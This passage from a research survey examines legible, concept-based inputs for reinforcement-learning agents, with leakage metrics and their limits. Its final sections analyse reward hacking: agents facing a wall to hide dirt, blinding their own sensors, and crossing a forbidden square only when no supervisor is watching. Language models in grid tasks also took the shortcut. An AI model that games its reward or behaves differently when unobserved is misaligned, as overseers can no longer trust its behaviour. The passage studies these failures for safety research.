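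Newer systems simplify the annotator's job. *ConceptTree* (2026), a method for robot arms, has a model such as GPT-5.1 judge only whether each concept is present in an image. A language model also writes the list of concepts from a task description. This removes most of the human labour, but no person has chosen the features unless someone reviews the list.

*CDE* reduces the damage from wrong labels by training its policy to reconstruct the concepts as a side task instead of taking them as input. A real robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts. However, the agent is not behind a bottleneck, so it can act on information the concepts leave out.

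### Scores against agents that see pixels

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with pixel agents after 20 million frames of training. The "guided" SCoBots were pruned by an expert and, in some games, given extra rewards. The table also includes pixel agents they trained under older settings. Higher scores are better in every case, including when they are negative.

| Game | SCoBots, guided | SCoBots, unguided | Pixels, same settings | Pixels, older settings | Human |
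|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137.4 | 106.6 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
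| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

The unguided column gives the fairer comparison, because the extra rewards account for some of the guided agents' lead in Kangaroo and Skiing. Even without guidance, SCoBots matched or beat the pixel agents in every game, if we count Freeway, where they trailed by less than a point, as a match. Guidance seems to have hurt the agent in Boxing, where its score dropped from 97 to 69. The expert had removed the fighters' previous positions and velocities, so the agent could no longer tell which way its opponent was moving. That may explain the drop, although nobody tested it separately.

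The pixel agents' results under the older settings are harder to dismiss. They scored about five times as much in Asterix and seventeen times as much in Kangaroo as they did under the newer settings, well above SCoBots in both games. The comparison with SCoBots isn't direct, because there are no SCoBots results under the older settings. Under the newer settings, the game ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats its previous action, and the agent acts on every fifth frame instead of every fourth. The older agents also trained on rewards clipped to a small range, which can make learning more stable, while the others trained on the raw scores.

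In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) later trained pixel agents in games that also repeat actions at random, but for 40 million frames. Their agents averaged 2,800 in Asterix, close to the 2,127 in the table. In Kangaroo they averaged 6,188, nearly eight times the table's 790. So the randomness alone can't explain the low Kangaroo score, and a better-trained pixel agent would probably have beaten SCoBots in that game.

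### The same objects in different coordinates

Derstroff and colleagues mainly studied how to represent an object's position. Most object-based agents receive absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. If a cauldron in Asterix is five pixels to the right of the player, the agent should go right, but the coordinates are different on every platform, so the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. The alternative, ORCA, subtracts the position and velocity of a chosen object, the anchor, from those of every object. With the player as the anchor, the cauldron is at (5, 0) on every platform.

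They trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five runs per game, and scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The figures below average the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme runs don't dominate. "Loss in altered games" is the drop in score when an agent plays a modified version of a game without further training. A transformer is a network that can process a list of objects in any order.

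| Agent | Score (human = 1) | Loss in altered games |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% |
| Simple network, absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 62% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4% |

A designer who had tried only absolute coordinates would have concluded that object features make an agent perform worse than pixels do, but with relative coordinates they make it perform better. State abstraction theory could not have predicted this, because relative positions can be calculated from absolute ones. Absolute coordinates therefore distinguish at least as many states, and their abstraction error can't be larger. The agents with absolute coordinates had all the information they needed but failed to learn from it.

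Results in individual games differed widely from the average. In Asterix, the transformer scored about 214,000 with relative coordinates and 11,000 with absolute ones, and Derstroff and colleagues attribute its larger gain mainly to a few games like this. In Pong, it scored 13 with relative coordinates and 18 with absolute ones, possibly because relative coordinates don't show where the paddle is on the screen. But when the researchers made Pong's opponent invisible, the agent with absolute coordinates fell to −20, while the one with relative coordinates scored 14. The pixel-based counterpart scored 17, so an agent could also avoid relying on the opponent without relative coordinates.

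The choice of anchor matters just as much. In a simple chasing game called Tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode when the anchor was the player and 20.7 when it was the target. It made only 1.4 when the anchor was a fixed landmark, about as few as with absolute coordinates, and 0.7 when it was an irrelevant moving object. The order of the list can also matter a lot. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the objects, the transformer lost almost no performance, but the simple network lost 85% to 93% because it had learned to rely on each object's position in the list.

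All of these encodings are equally easy for a person to read, and a designer could pick one without much thought. ORBiT's decisions are harder to read because, although its inputs have names, the transformer that turns them into actions is as opaque as any other network. Nobody has shown that a decision tree could reproduce its play.

### Misread objects and mazes

These scores all depend on extractors that read the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues imitated a realistic detector by making their extractor miss objects 5% of the time and adding random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Neural agents trained on these readings did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the test didn't include the decision trees, and random errors are milder than those of a detector that always overlooks the same kind of object. Delfosse and colleagues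 also report that performance drops when a learned extractor replaces the perfect one after training.

Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used a learned extractor from the start. They trained it to find objects in images without labels, froze it, and then trained an agent that plans ahead using its output. In two simulated robot tasks, touching the right object and lifting a block, the agent did about as well as a similar planner that doesn't divide the scene into objects. The extractor describes each object with a list of unnamed numbers, so a designer would still need labels to make the description legible. Vakhitov and colleagues consider the difficulty of separating realistic scenes into objects a major barrier to using their method in the real world.

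Some scenes don't suit a list of objects even when the extractor is perfect. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost ten pixels away may be about to catch the player or may be on the other side of a wall, and distance alone doesn't distinguish the two. Delfosse and colleagues name mazes as a limitation of SCoBots and suggest adding path-finding methods, which could supply features such as the length of the route to the ghost. In Derstroff and colleagues' experiments, pixel agents scored 3,907 in Ms. Pac-Man and the best object-based agent scored 3,643. In Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, the scores were 578 and 347. But object-based agents matched pixel agents in Alien, another maze game, so the problem isn't universal.

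*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single object-centric design works in every environment, and proposes a compromise that keeps the pixels of the relevant objects and masks everything else. On Atari games, agents trained this way performed as well as or better than ordinary pixel agents and were more robust to changes in the game. A person can view the agent's masked input, but it contains no named values to read or correct.

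### Policies written as rules or programs

A designer can also make $f$ legible from the start, as a set of logical rules or a computer program. A rule might tell the agent to go right if it is to the left of a ladder. Someone then has to define "left of", and *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correct definition depends on the game. In Kangaroo, the player must be on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, height doesn't matter, and in Skiing, the player's position is measured from the midpoint between two flags.

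GRAIL starts with a language model's generic definition of a concept and adjusts it during training. If training keeps the definition too close to the original, the agent earns less reward, but if the definition can change too freely, the concept may lose its meaning. In simplified versions of the three games, GRAIL matched or beat agents with handwritten definitions. It also has a neural policy that takes the image directly as input, so the image can affect the agent's actions without passing through the rules.

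Language models can now write the whole policy. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of a game's objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. The model wrote a Python program to play the game and revised it after each attempt. Judged by the best episode in each run, the programs did better on three of six Atari games than PPO agents trained for 20 million steps, and lost in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The Pong program still scored 18, after seven calls to the model and about 25,000 steps of play.

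Before the revision that produced this score, the program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The revised program aimed for where the ball would be five steps later and allowed a smaller error, and the score rose from −8 to 18. Most episodes (72%) scored below the best program found so far in the same run, so Ahmed and colleagues always kept a copy of the best one.

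*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to multiplayer games and reports performance competitive with standard methods. But the programming language can itself restrict the agent. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs in a small special-purpose language, warns that the agent may settle on a readable but inferior program if the best strategy needs something the language lacks, such as a loop. Ahmed and colleagues' Atari programs are written in Python, which has loops, but they still receive only the list of objects.

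## Checking that each feature carries only what its label says

A trained concept predictor can give the right answer and still pass on other information, which is called leakage. Suppose a robot's camera network predicts the concept "obstacle present" as a probability. When there is an obstacle, the network outputs 0.99 if the floor is wet and 0.90 if it is dry. A person checking the reading sees "yes" both times. But the decision layer $f$ receives the number itself, and it can learn to brake earlier at 0.99 than at 0.90. The robot would then be acting on whether the floor is wet, which is not on the designer's list of concepts.

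When $g$ and $f$ train jointly, such a code adds very little to the concept loss. If the correct label is "yes", the loss is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ on the wet floor and $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$ on the dry one. If skidding carries a large penalty, the reward gained by telling the floors apart can easily outweigh that difference.

Leakage can also spoil corrections. Suppose the network misses an obstacle on a dry floor and a person overwrites the reading. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to replace the reading with the 95th percentile of the values the unit normally takes. If obstacles and wet floors are both common, that value is 0.99, so the correction also gives the decision layer a false signal that the floor is wet.

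In 2021, Margeloiu found leakage in jointly trained networks. Mahinpei and colleagues found that year that it also occurs when $g$ is trained before $f$, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). Havasi and colleagues (2022) traced leakage to concept sets that don't fully determine the right answer, and proposed giving the decision layer only predictions rounded to yes or no.

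### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that an ordinary concept bottleneck isn't really a bottleneck. Training encourages each unit $Z_j$ to predict its concept $C_j$, which raises the mutual information $I(Z_j; C_j)$, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. But it doesn't discourage the unit from encoding other information as well. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

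Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that the unit carries about the input $X$ beyond the concept itself. It is zero when the unit's value depends on the concept alone. Since nobody can compute this quantity directly, the method gives each unit a target, 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and penalises the squared distance from it. In the robot example, this would pull the readings for wet and dry floors towards the same number. A weight, $\gamma$, sets the strength of the penalty.

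To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some facts about the images from the concept set and measured how much the bottleneck still revealed about those facts. "Hidden information" below is the average share of the uncertainty about a withheld fact that the bottleneck removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Hidden information: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty | Task accuracy: no penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
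|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

The Shapes3D result is the clearest demonstration of leakage. The task was to name an object's shape, and the only concepts were its colour and size, which give almost no information about shape. The ordinary model predicted both concepts perfectly and also named the shape correctly every time. Two models that passed only rounded concepts to the decision layer were right 29.7% of the time. The ordinary model's "colour" and "size" units must therefore also have carried information about shape.

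Such measurements can miss information that the bottleneck still carries. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed nearly all the information about the withheld facts, the colours of the floor and walls, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. The bottleneck must still have been encoding the shape, which the measurement didn't cover.

The penalty did much less on photographs. Even the strong version left almost all of the hidden information in place on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot, and suggest that success depends on the network's capacity. A robot's camera images are probably more like CIFAR-10 than Shapes3D.

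Networks also retain information they don't need. The orientation of the scene in Shapes3D is irrelevant to the task, but the ordinary bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it. Even the weak penalty cut this to zero, presumably because discarding the information did not hurt performance.

### Measuring leakage and finding its causes

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores. The concepts-task leakage score compares what a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the right answer $y$ with what the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

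$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, whether or not there is an obstacle, and $y$ is whether the robot should brake early, which depends only on the floor. Suppose too that without an obstacle the network outputs 0.10 on wet floors and 0.01 on dry ones. The score is then 1, because $y$ can be determined from the predicted value, while the true obstacle label gives no information about it. The interconcept leakage score makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts, to detect whether one concept's value carries more information about another than it should.

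Ordinary accuracy figures can miss even severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple objects, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. The second model had learned to depend on something in its predicted concepts that the true ones lacked. Across eight datasets, this kind of loss correlated with the concepts-task score at between 0.49 and 0.84, and with the interconcept score at between 0.41 and 0.86.

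An older measure, the oracle impurity score, did worse in most of these comparisons and had no correlation with the loss on images of skin lesions. It was also clearly positive for models that could not leak. Almudévar and colleagues, however, found that it tracked hidden information well and recommend it for tuning their penalty. Given the false positives, using it to compare versions of one model seems safer than treating a single reading as proof of leakage.

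Both of Parisini and colleagues' scores assess concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss a fact that only a combination reveals. If two readings each drift slightly up or down, and the floor is wet whenever they drift in the same direction, you can't learn anything about the floor from either reading alone. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by considering the whole bottleneck at once. They use two classifiers to estimate $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, which is how *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage. One classifier predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. The more the second improves on the first, the greater the estimated leakage.

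The estimate's accuracy depends on how good the classifiers are. In tests on artificial data, Makonnen and colleagues found that the estimate usually fell when they reduced the leakage, but its size depended heavily on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to identify four causes of leakage:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as they gave the concept loss more weight, but only to a minimum above zero. With too much weight, some models failed to learn the task and others began to leak more again.
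- **Readings with room to spare.** A yes-or-no concept needs two values. A probability has many more, and models used them. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities did.
- **An incomplete concept set.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A decision layer that is too simple.** When the answer depended on the concepts in a way that a linear layer couldn't represent, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the predictor did part of the calculation and passed on the result inside the concepts.

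The last cause is a problem for designers who also want the decision rule to be readable. If they choose a very simple $f$ and train it jointly with $g$, they may get a rule that is easy to read but whose inputs no longer match their labels.

Parisini and colleagues advise training several classifiers on the true concept values, starting with a linear one, before building any concept predictor. If even the most flexible classifier does badly, the concept set is incomplete. If no further concepts are available, they advise concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with the data at hand. Otherwise, the builder should choose readings no more expressive than the labels and use the leakage scores to tune the weight on the concept loss.

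They also state that a "hard" bottleneck, which passes on only rounded values and has a decision layer trained on true concepts, can't leak. However, Makonnen and colleagues report Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that rounded concepts still leak, though less. The two claims probably differ because of how $f$ is trained. If $f$ trains on rounded predictions, it can learn from the pattern of mistakes. For example, a network that mistakes reflections for obstacles will report more obstacles on wet floors. An $f$ trained only on true values has no chance to learn this pattern.

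### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will require. A model that uses only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The better goal, on this view, is "benign" leakage, which has to meet two conditions. The first is that the leftover part of the representation, $R$, contains everything relevant that the concepts omit:

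$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The second is that each concept's entire contribution to the answer sits in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting it. A correction then leaves the leaked information intact.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the model's error when every predicted concept is replaced by its true value. The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled units alongside its 22 concepts, which could carry plenty of information beyond those concepts. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a strict model whose two parts were trained separately. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the one with unlabelled units improved more when its concepts were corrected.

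Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. The leaky and strict models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, while two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. By the usual measures, the leaky model therefore looked as interpretable as the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that no one can test whether leakage makes models uninterpretable until the people who claim it does define interpretability, and adds that a partial explanation is still useful.

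This seriously challenges the idea that any leakage ruins a model. The evidence about what drives the model's decisions is weaker. Looking at the five largest weights reveals little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and those unlabelled units are the most likely source of the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy. That gap may also overstate how much accuracy is lost because concepts are missing. A classifier trained by Parisini and colleagues reached 84% accuracy when given the true values of 22 bird concepts. If the two sets of concepts were similar, much of the strict model's error came from incorrectly predicting the concepts it had.

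Leakage can make a model respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects one of the lists. On two of five datasets, models trained with corrections put more information about the answer into whichever list the correct value would select, so correcting a concept also gave the model information about the answer. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) have since proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

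The disagreement is partly about what the bottleneck is for. Espinosa Zarlenga wants accurate models that respond to corrections, and sets aside the concern that leakage helps models learn shortcuts, calling it legitimate but common to all neural networks. Someone who confines an agent to keep information from it can't set that concern aside. If the agent still receives a misleading cue that the designer left out, the restriction has failed, however well the agent responds to corrections.

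When the concept set is incomplete, a strict bottleneck therefore reduces the agent's performance, while a loose one lets features carry information that their labels don't describe. Designers can instead put the extra information in separate, openly unlabelled units. This is more transparent than hiding it in the labelled features, but the agent is then no longer confined to legible features. Adding the missing concepts avoids this trade-off, if the designer can work out what they are.

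### Agents trained by reward

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification. The mechanism should also apply to agents whenever $g$ is a trained network, because reward can shape its outputs just as a classification loss can. It doesn't apply when ordinary code computes the features from a simulator, as in the main SCoBots experiments, because training can't alter that code to encode extra information. These features may still be correlated with something the designer left out.

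Leakage also weakens the guarantees of state abstraction theory, because an agent that can tell a feature value of 0.99 from one of 0.90 can distinguish states that the designer believed were merged. This follows from the definitions, and it means the remaining features can still give the agent information about a feature the designer removed.

Freezing $g$ prevents training on reward from adding new codes to its outputs, but $f$ can still use extra information those outputs already contain. For example, reflections from a wet floor may make the image harder to read and change $g$'s confidence about obstacles, and $f$ can learn to exploit that change. Mahinpei and colleagues found this leakage in models trained in two stages, and LICORICE is exposed to it too. LICORICE achieved high Pong scores with inaccurate concepts, which is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it.

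Training $f$ on true feature values and rounding the predictions later would prevent this. But $f$ would then never learn to handle the predictor's mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues saw performance drop when they swapped in a learned extractor after training.

Few studies have measured leakage in reinforcement learning. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which includes the work on concept-based agents by Grupen and colleagues, reports one test. Agents trained jointly on reward and concepts played Clean Up, a game that involves clearing pollution and collecting apples. At every step, the test replaced all of their concept estimates with the true values. If the estimates had carried a lot of extra information, the agents' reward should have dropped sharply. It fell only slightly, which the work interprets as a sign of some leakage, but not much.

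That reading may be too optimistic. Parisini and colleagues warn that although a drop after corrections is good evidence of leakage, the lack of a drop is poor evidence against it. The agents also saw only a five-by-five window of the game, while the true values could include the positions of things outside it. This extra information may have raised their reward and hidden part of the damage.

A second experiment in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* compared joint training with a version in which reward couldn't alter the concept predictor. Agents in a cooking game earned about the same reward either way. They therefore gained no visible advantage from being able to distort their concepts during joint training, although the concepts in both versions could still have carried information beyond their labels.

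The same work shows that stronger concept supervision is a limited remedy for agents. Agents trained with concept supervision matched ordinary agents when the weight on the concept loss was 0.5 or less, but their reward fell when the weight exceeded 0.75. At weights of 5 or more, their reward fell to zero in every environment except the simplest kitchen.

### Checks a builder can run

The easiest check is to round each yes-or-no prediction to 0 or 1 before it reaches $f$, then run the agent again without retraining. If the score drops, $f$ was using the fractional values. The builder can then retrain $f$ on the rounded values. If the score recovers, the agent didn't need the extra information. If it doesn't, the concept set is probably incomplete or the predictions too inaccurate. For numerical features such as positions, it is reasonable to round to the precision the overseer sees. If the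 display shows 3.0 when the value is 3.0007, the hidden digits could encode other information.

Leakage scores require a set of states with true concept labels and a right answer $y$. A reward-trained agent has no right answer. One substitute is the action an unrestricted reference agent would choose, though this is an extrapolation from image classification. The scores are most useful for comparing versions of an agent. A related test in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the answer and adds the rest one by one. At each stage it checks whether the predicted values contain more information about the answer than the true ones do.

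*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a more drastic test that retrains the whole model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, and any accuracy above that is leakage. For an agent, the baseline would be the best score a policy could get while ignoring its input, and the test would require a second full training run.

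The most direct check is to try to predict unlisted facts from the bottleneck. The builder picks a fact that the features shouldn't carry, such as whether the floor is wet, and records it for a sample of states. One classifier then predicts the fact from the true concept values, and another from those values plus the bottleneck's actual outputs. If the second classifier does better on new states, the bottleneck is leaking that fact. A simulator can supply the labels automatically, so the builder can test dozens of facts, beginning with any cue they removed on purpose. Finding no leak of the tested facts doesn't rule out leaks of others.

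## Which reward hacks the restriction removes and which it leaves

Even if every feature carries exactly what its label says, the agent can still raise its proxy reward at the expense of the true one. A bottleneck rules out some reward hacks by limiting which policies the agent can follow, but many others need so little information that no bottleneck prevents them.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

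Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, so whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies the agent can choose from. Suppose the owner of the household robot in their example values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy counts every clean room as 1. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is also worth more to the owner. If a clean kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

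A robot that can act at random can hack even the first version. Switching from cleaning the kitchen nine times out of ten to cleaning the attic every time raises its proxy score from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the actual value of its work from 1.8 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is almost unavoidable. If a set of policies includes a policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities, any two rewards are hackable on that set unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

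The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Slight adjustments to the policy can push these counts in any direction the environment allows. If two rewards don't increase in the same direction, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other, and the policies before and after it form the hackable pair.

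The theorem applies to the set of all policies, including those that act at random. It also applies if we consider only policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, or only those that nearly always take the same action in each state. Training the agent well or making it almost predictable therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion.

Finite sets of policies, such as all those that never act at random, are more promising because every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that differs from it in a meaningful way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. But the designer still has to find such a proxy, and there may be few to choose from. In a problem with two states and two actions, which has four policies without randomness, Skalse and colleagues found that for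 any strict ranking the true reward gave these policies, a simplified proxy could treat only one pair as equal.

Hackability is also a much weaker condition than actual hacking. It requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never make that change.

### What a bottleneck does to the theorem

An agent behind a bottleneck can't change its action probabilities in one state without changing them in every state with the same feature values. The remaining policies are a thin slice of the full set, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Skalse and colleagues give one example of a thin, infinite set on which a proxy is unhackable and another on which it is hackable, but leave the general case open.

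The impossibility theorem still applies in full when the features' next values depend only on their current values and the agent's action, and both rewards depend only on the features and the action. Skalse and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their theorem. Under these conditions, the features form a smaller MDP of their own. The bottleneck allows exactly the policies of this smaller MDP, including the random ones, and they have the same values as in the original MDP. The agent can therefore hack the proxy using legible features alone.

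Many designers would be pleased with a feature list that meets these conditions. Bisimulation, the strictest kind of state abstraction, already guarantees them for the transitions and the proxy reward. If the designer also lists everything that matters to the true reward, the agent has all the information it needs to exploit any difference between the two rewards.

The cleaning robot's features don't form an MDP, because whether dirt comes into view depends on the dirt's location, which the robot has no feature for. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves such partially observed problems to future work. However, one step of its proof requires only that values change smoothly with the action probabilities, and they still do with a bottleneck. So a bottleneck can make a pair of rewards unhackable only if it rules out every small change to the confined agent's policy that would raise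 the proxy and lower the true reward.

### A hack that needs one feature

The cleaning robot can hack its one-point rule by turning its camera towards a wall until "dirt visible" reads false, and then waiting. If one turn is enough, this earns at least 9 of a possible 10 points with $\gamma = 0.9$. The reading is accurate, since no dirt is visible.

Taking away more features could make the problem worse. A robot that doesn't know its position can't plan a route around the room, but it can still face the wall. Any restriction that impairs actual cleaning more than it impairs the hack makes the hack more attractive by comparison.

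*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a similar trap in a small grid where an agent waters tomato plants. The agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. On one square, a bucket covers the agent's head and makes every plant look watered. The designer has to fix the reward, because the agent needs only its own position to find that square and stay on it, and shortening its list of inputs won't solve the problem.

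### Not seeing a thing and not affecting it

A robot without a vase feature can still break the vase by accident, even though it can't aim at it. In a room of 25 squares where the vase is equally likely to be on any square, a robot that drives over 20 different squares a day will break the vase on 80% of days.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) includes a grid in which a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal. If the vase always stands there, hiding it from the agent doesn't change the agent's route, because the path through the vase is still the fastest.

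In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, a box blocks the agent's path. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box straight down into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, earns a visible reward of 45 and a true reward of 35. A slightly longer route that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both rewards. The box starts in the same place every time, so an agent that knows only its own position can learn the 45-point route.

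An agent can exploit something it can't see if it can detect the result. Suppose the vase is full of water, and breaking it shorts out the lamp. In the dark, the robot sees no dirt and earns a point at every step. A robot with a vase feature would drive straight at the vase, while one without the feature could sweep the room until its dirt reading turned false and stayed that way, which would take 13 squares on average in a room of 25. Removing the vase feature would therefore delay this hack but not prevent it. To protect the vase, the designer would have to limit where the robot can go or what it can do there.

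### Withholding a feature on purpose

Hiding information works better against an agent that misbehaves selectively. Leike and colleagues mention diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. In their "absent supervisor" grid, the agent can reach the goal faster by crossing a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The true reward always deducts 30 points for crossing, but the proxy reward deducts them only when the supervisor is present.

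*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives the payoff of each route, from which these averages follow:

| Policy | Visible reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long way | 41 | 41 |
| Always cross | 32 | 17 |
| Cross only when the supervisor is absent | 44 | 29 |

An agent that can see the supervisor earns the most proxy reward by crossing only when unobserved. If the designer hides the supervisor's presence, the agent must either always cross or always take the long way. Taking the long way earns more under both the proxy and the true reward, so hiding that one feature removes the hack.

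This only works if the supervisor is present often enough. If the supervisor is present in a fraction $p$ of episodes, always crossing earns $47 - 30p$ on average, which is more than 41 whenever $p$ is below 0.2. The blind agent will then cross every time, but it will also do so in front of the supervisor, so the misbehaviour will be easy to catch.

The designer also has to make sure that no other feature reveals whether the supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues modelled this problem deliberately, because they think some correlates of supervision are unavoidable. Suppose the supervisor is present half the time, and one of the agent's features records whether the corridor light is on. If the light matches the supervisor's presence in 90% of episodes, crossing when the light is off earns 44 points on average, which beats the long way. The hack returns once the light matches in more than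 80% of episodes.

Several weak cues can combine into a strong one, and leakage can add more. A builder can check whether the bottleneck's outputs predict the supervisor's presence, but average accuracy can mislead. If a feature value appears in only 5% of episodes, always when the supervisor is away, it barely improves the average, but the agent can cross safely whenever that value appears.

Leike and colleagues suggest penalising the agent for any statistical link between its actions and the supervisor's presence, so the designer doesn't have to know which feature reveals that presence. They also suggest random inspections, which give the agent a constant incentive to behave as if someone were watching.

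Blinding an agent to supervision won't help if it misbehaves whether or not anyone is watching. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of these grids. In the supervisor grid, all four favoured the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 of true reward. The gap of 14.7 is close to the 15 points we would expect if it crossed the forbidden square in every unsupervised episode. But the prompts didn't explain the rewards, so the models may not have known that the square was forbidden.

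Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a much broader case for withholding information in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. A system that can't predict people is less able to manipulate them, and people's judgement of its work is a more independent check. They also acknowledged that many useful tasks require understanding people, and that a system may form an implicit model of them anyway. The corridor light is a small example of the second difficulty. Another objection is that a robot with no feature for people can't steer around them.

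### Sorting the recorded cases

Most well-known reward hacks don't depend on illegible inputs. The verdicts below are inferences, except where the agent's inputs were already legible.

| Case | What the agent exploited | Would legible inputs have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Points available without finishing the race | No, the boat's position is enough |
| Qbert | A bug that pays out points | Probably not |
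| Simulated runner | Errors in simulated physics | No, the inputs were already legible |
| Traffic control | Average speed as a stand-in for travel time | No, the inputs were already legible |
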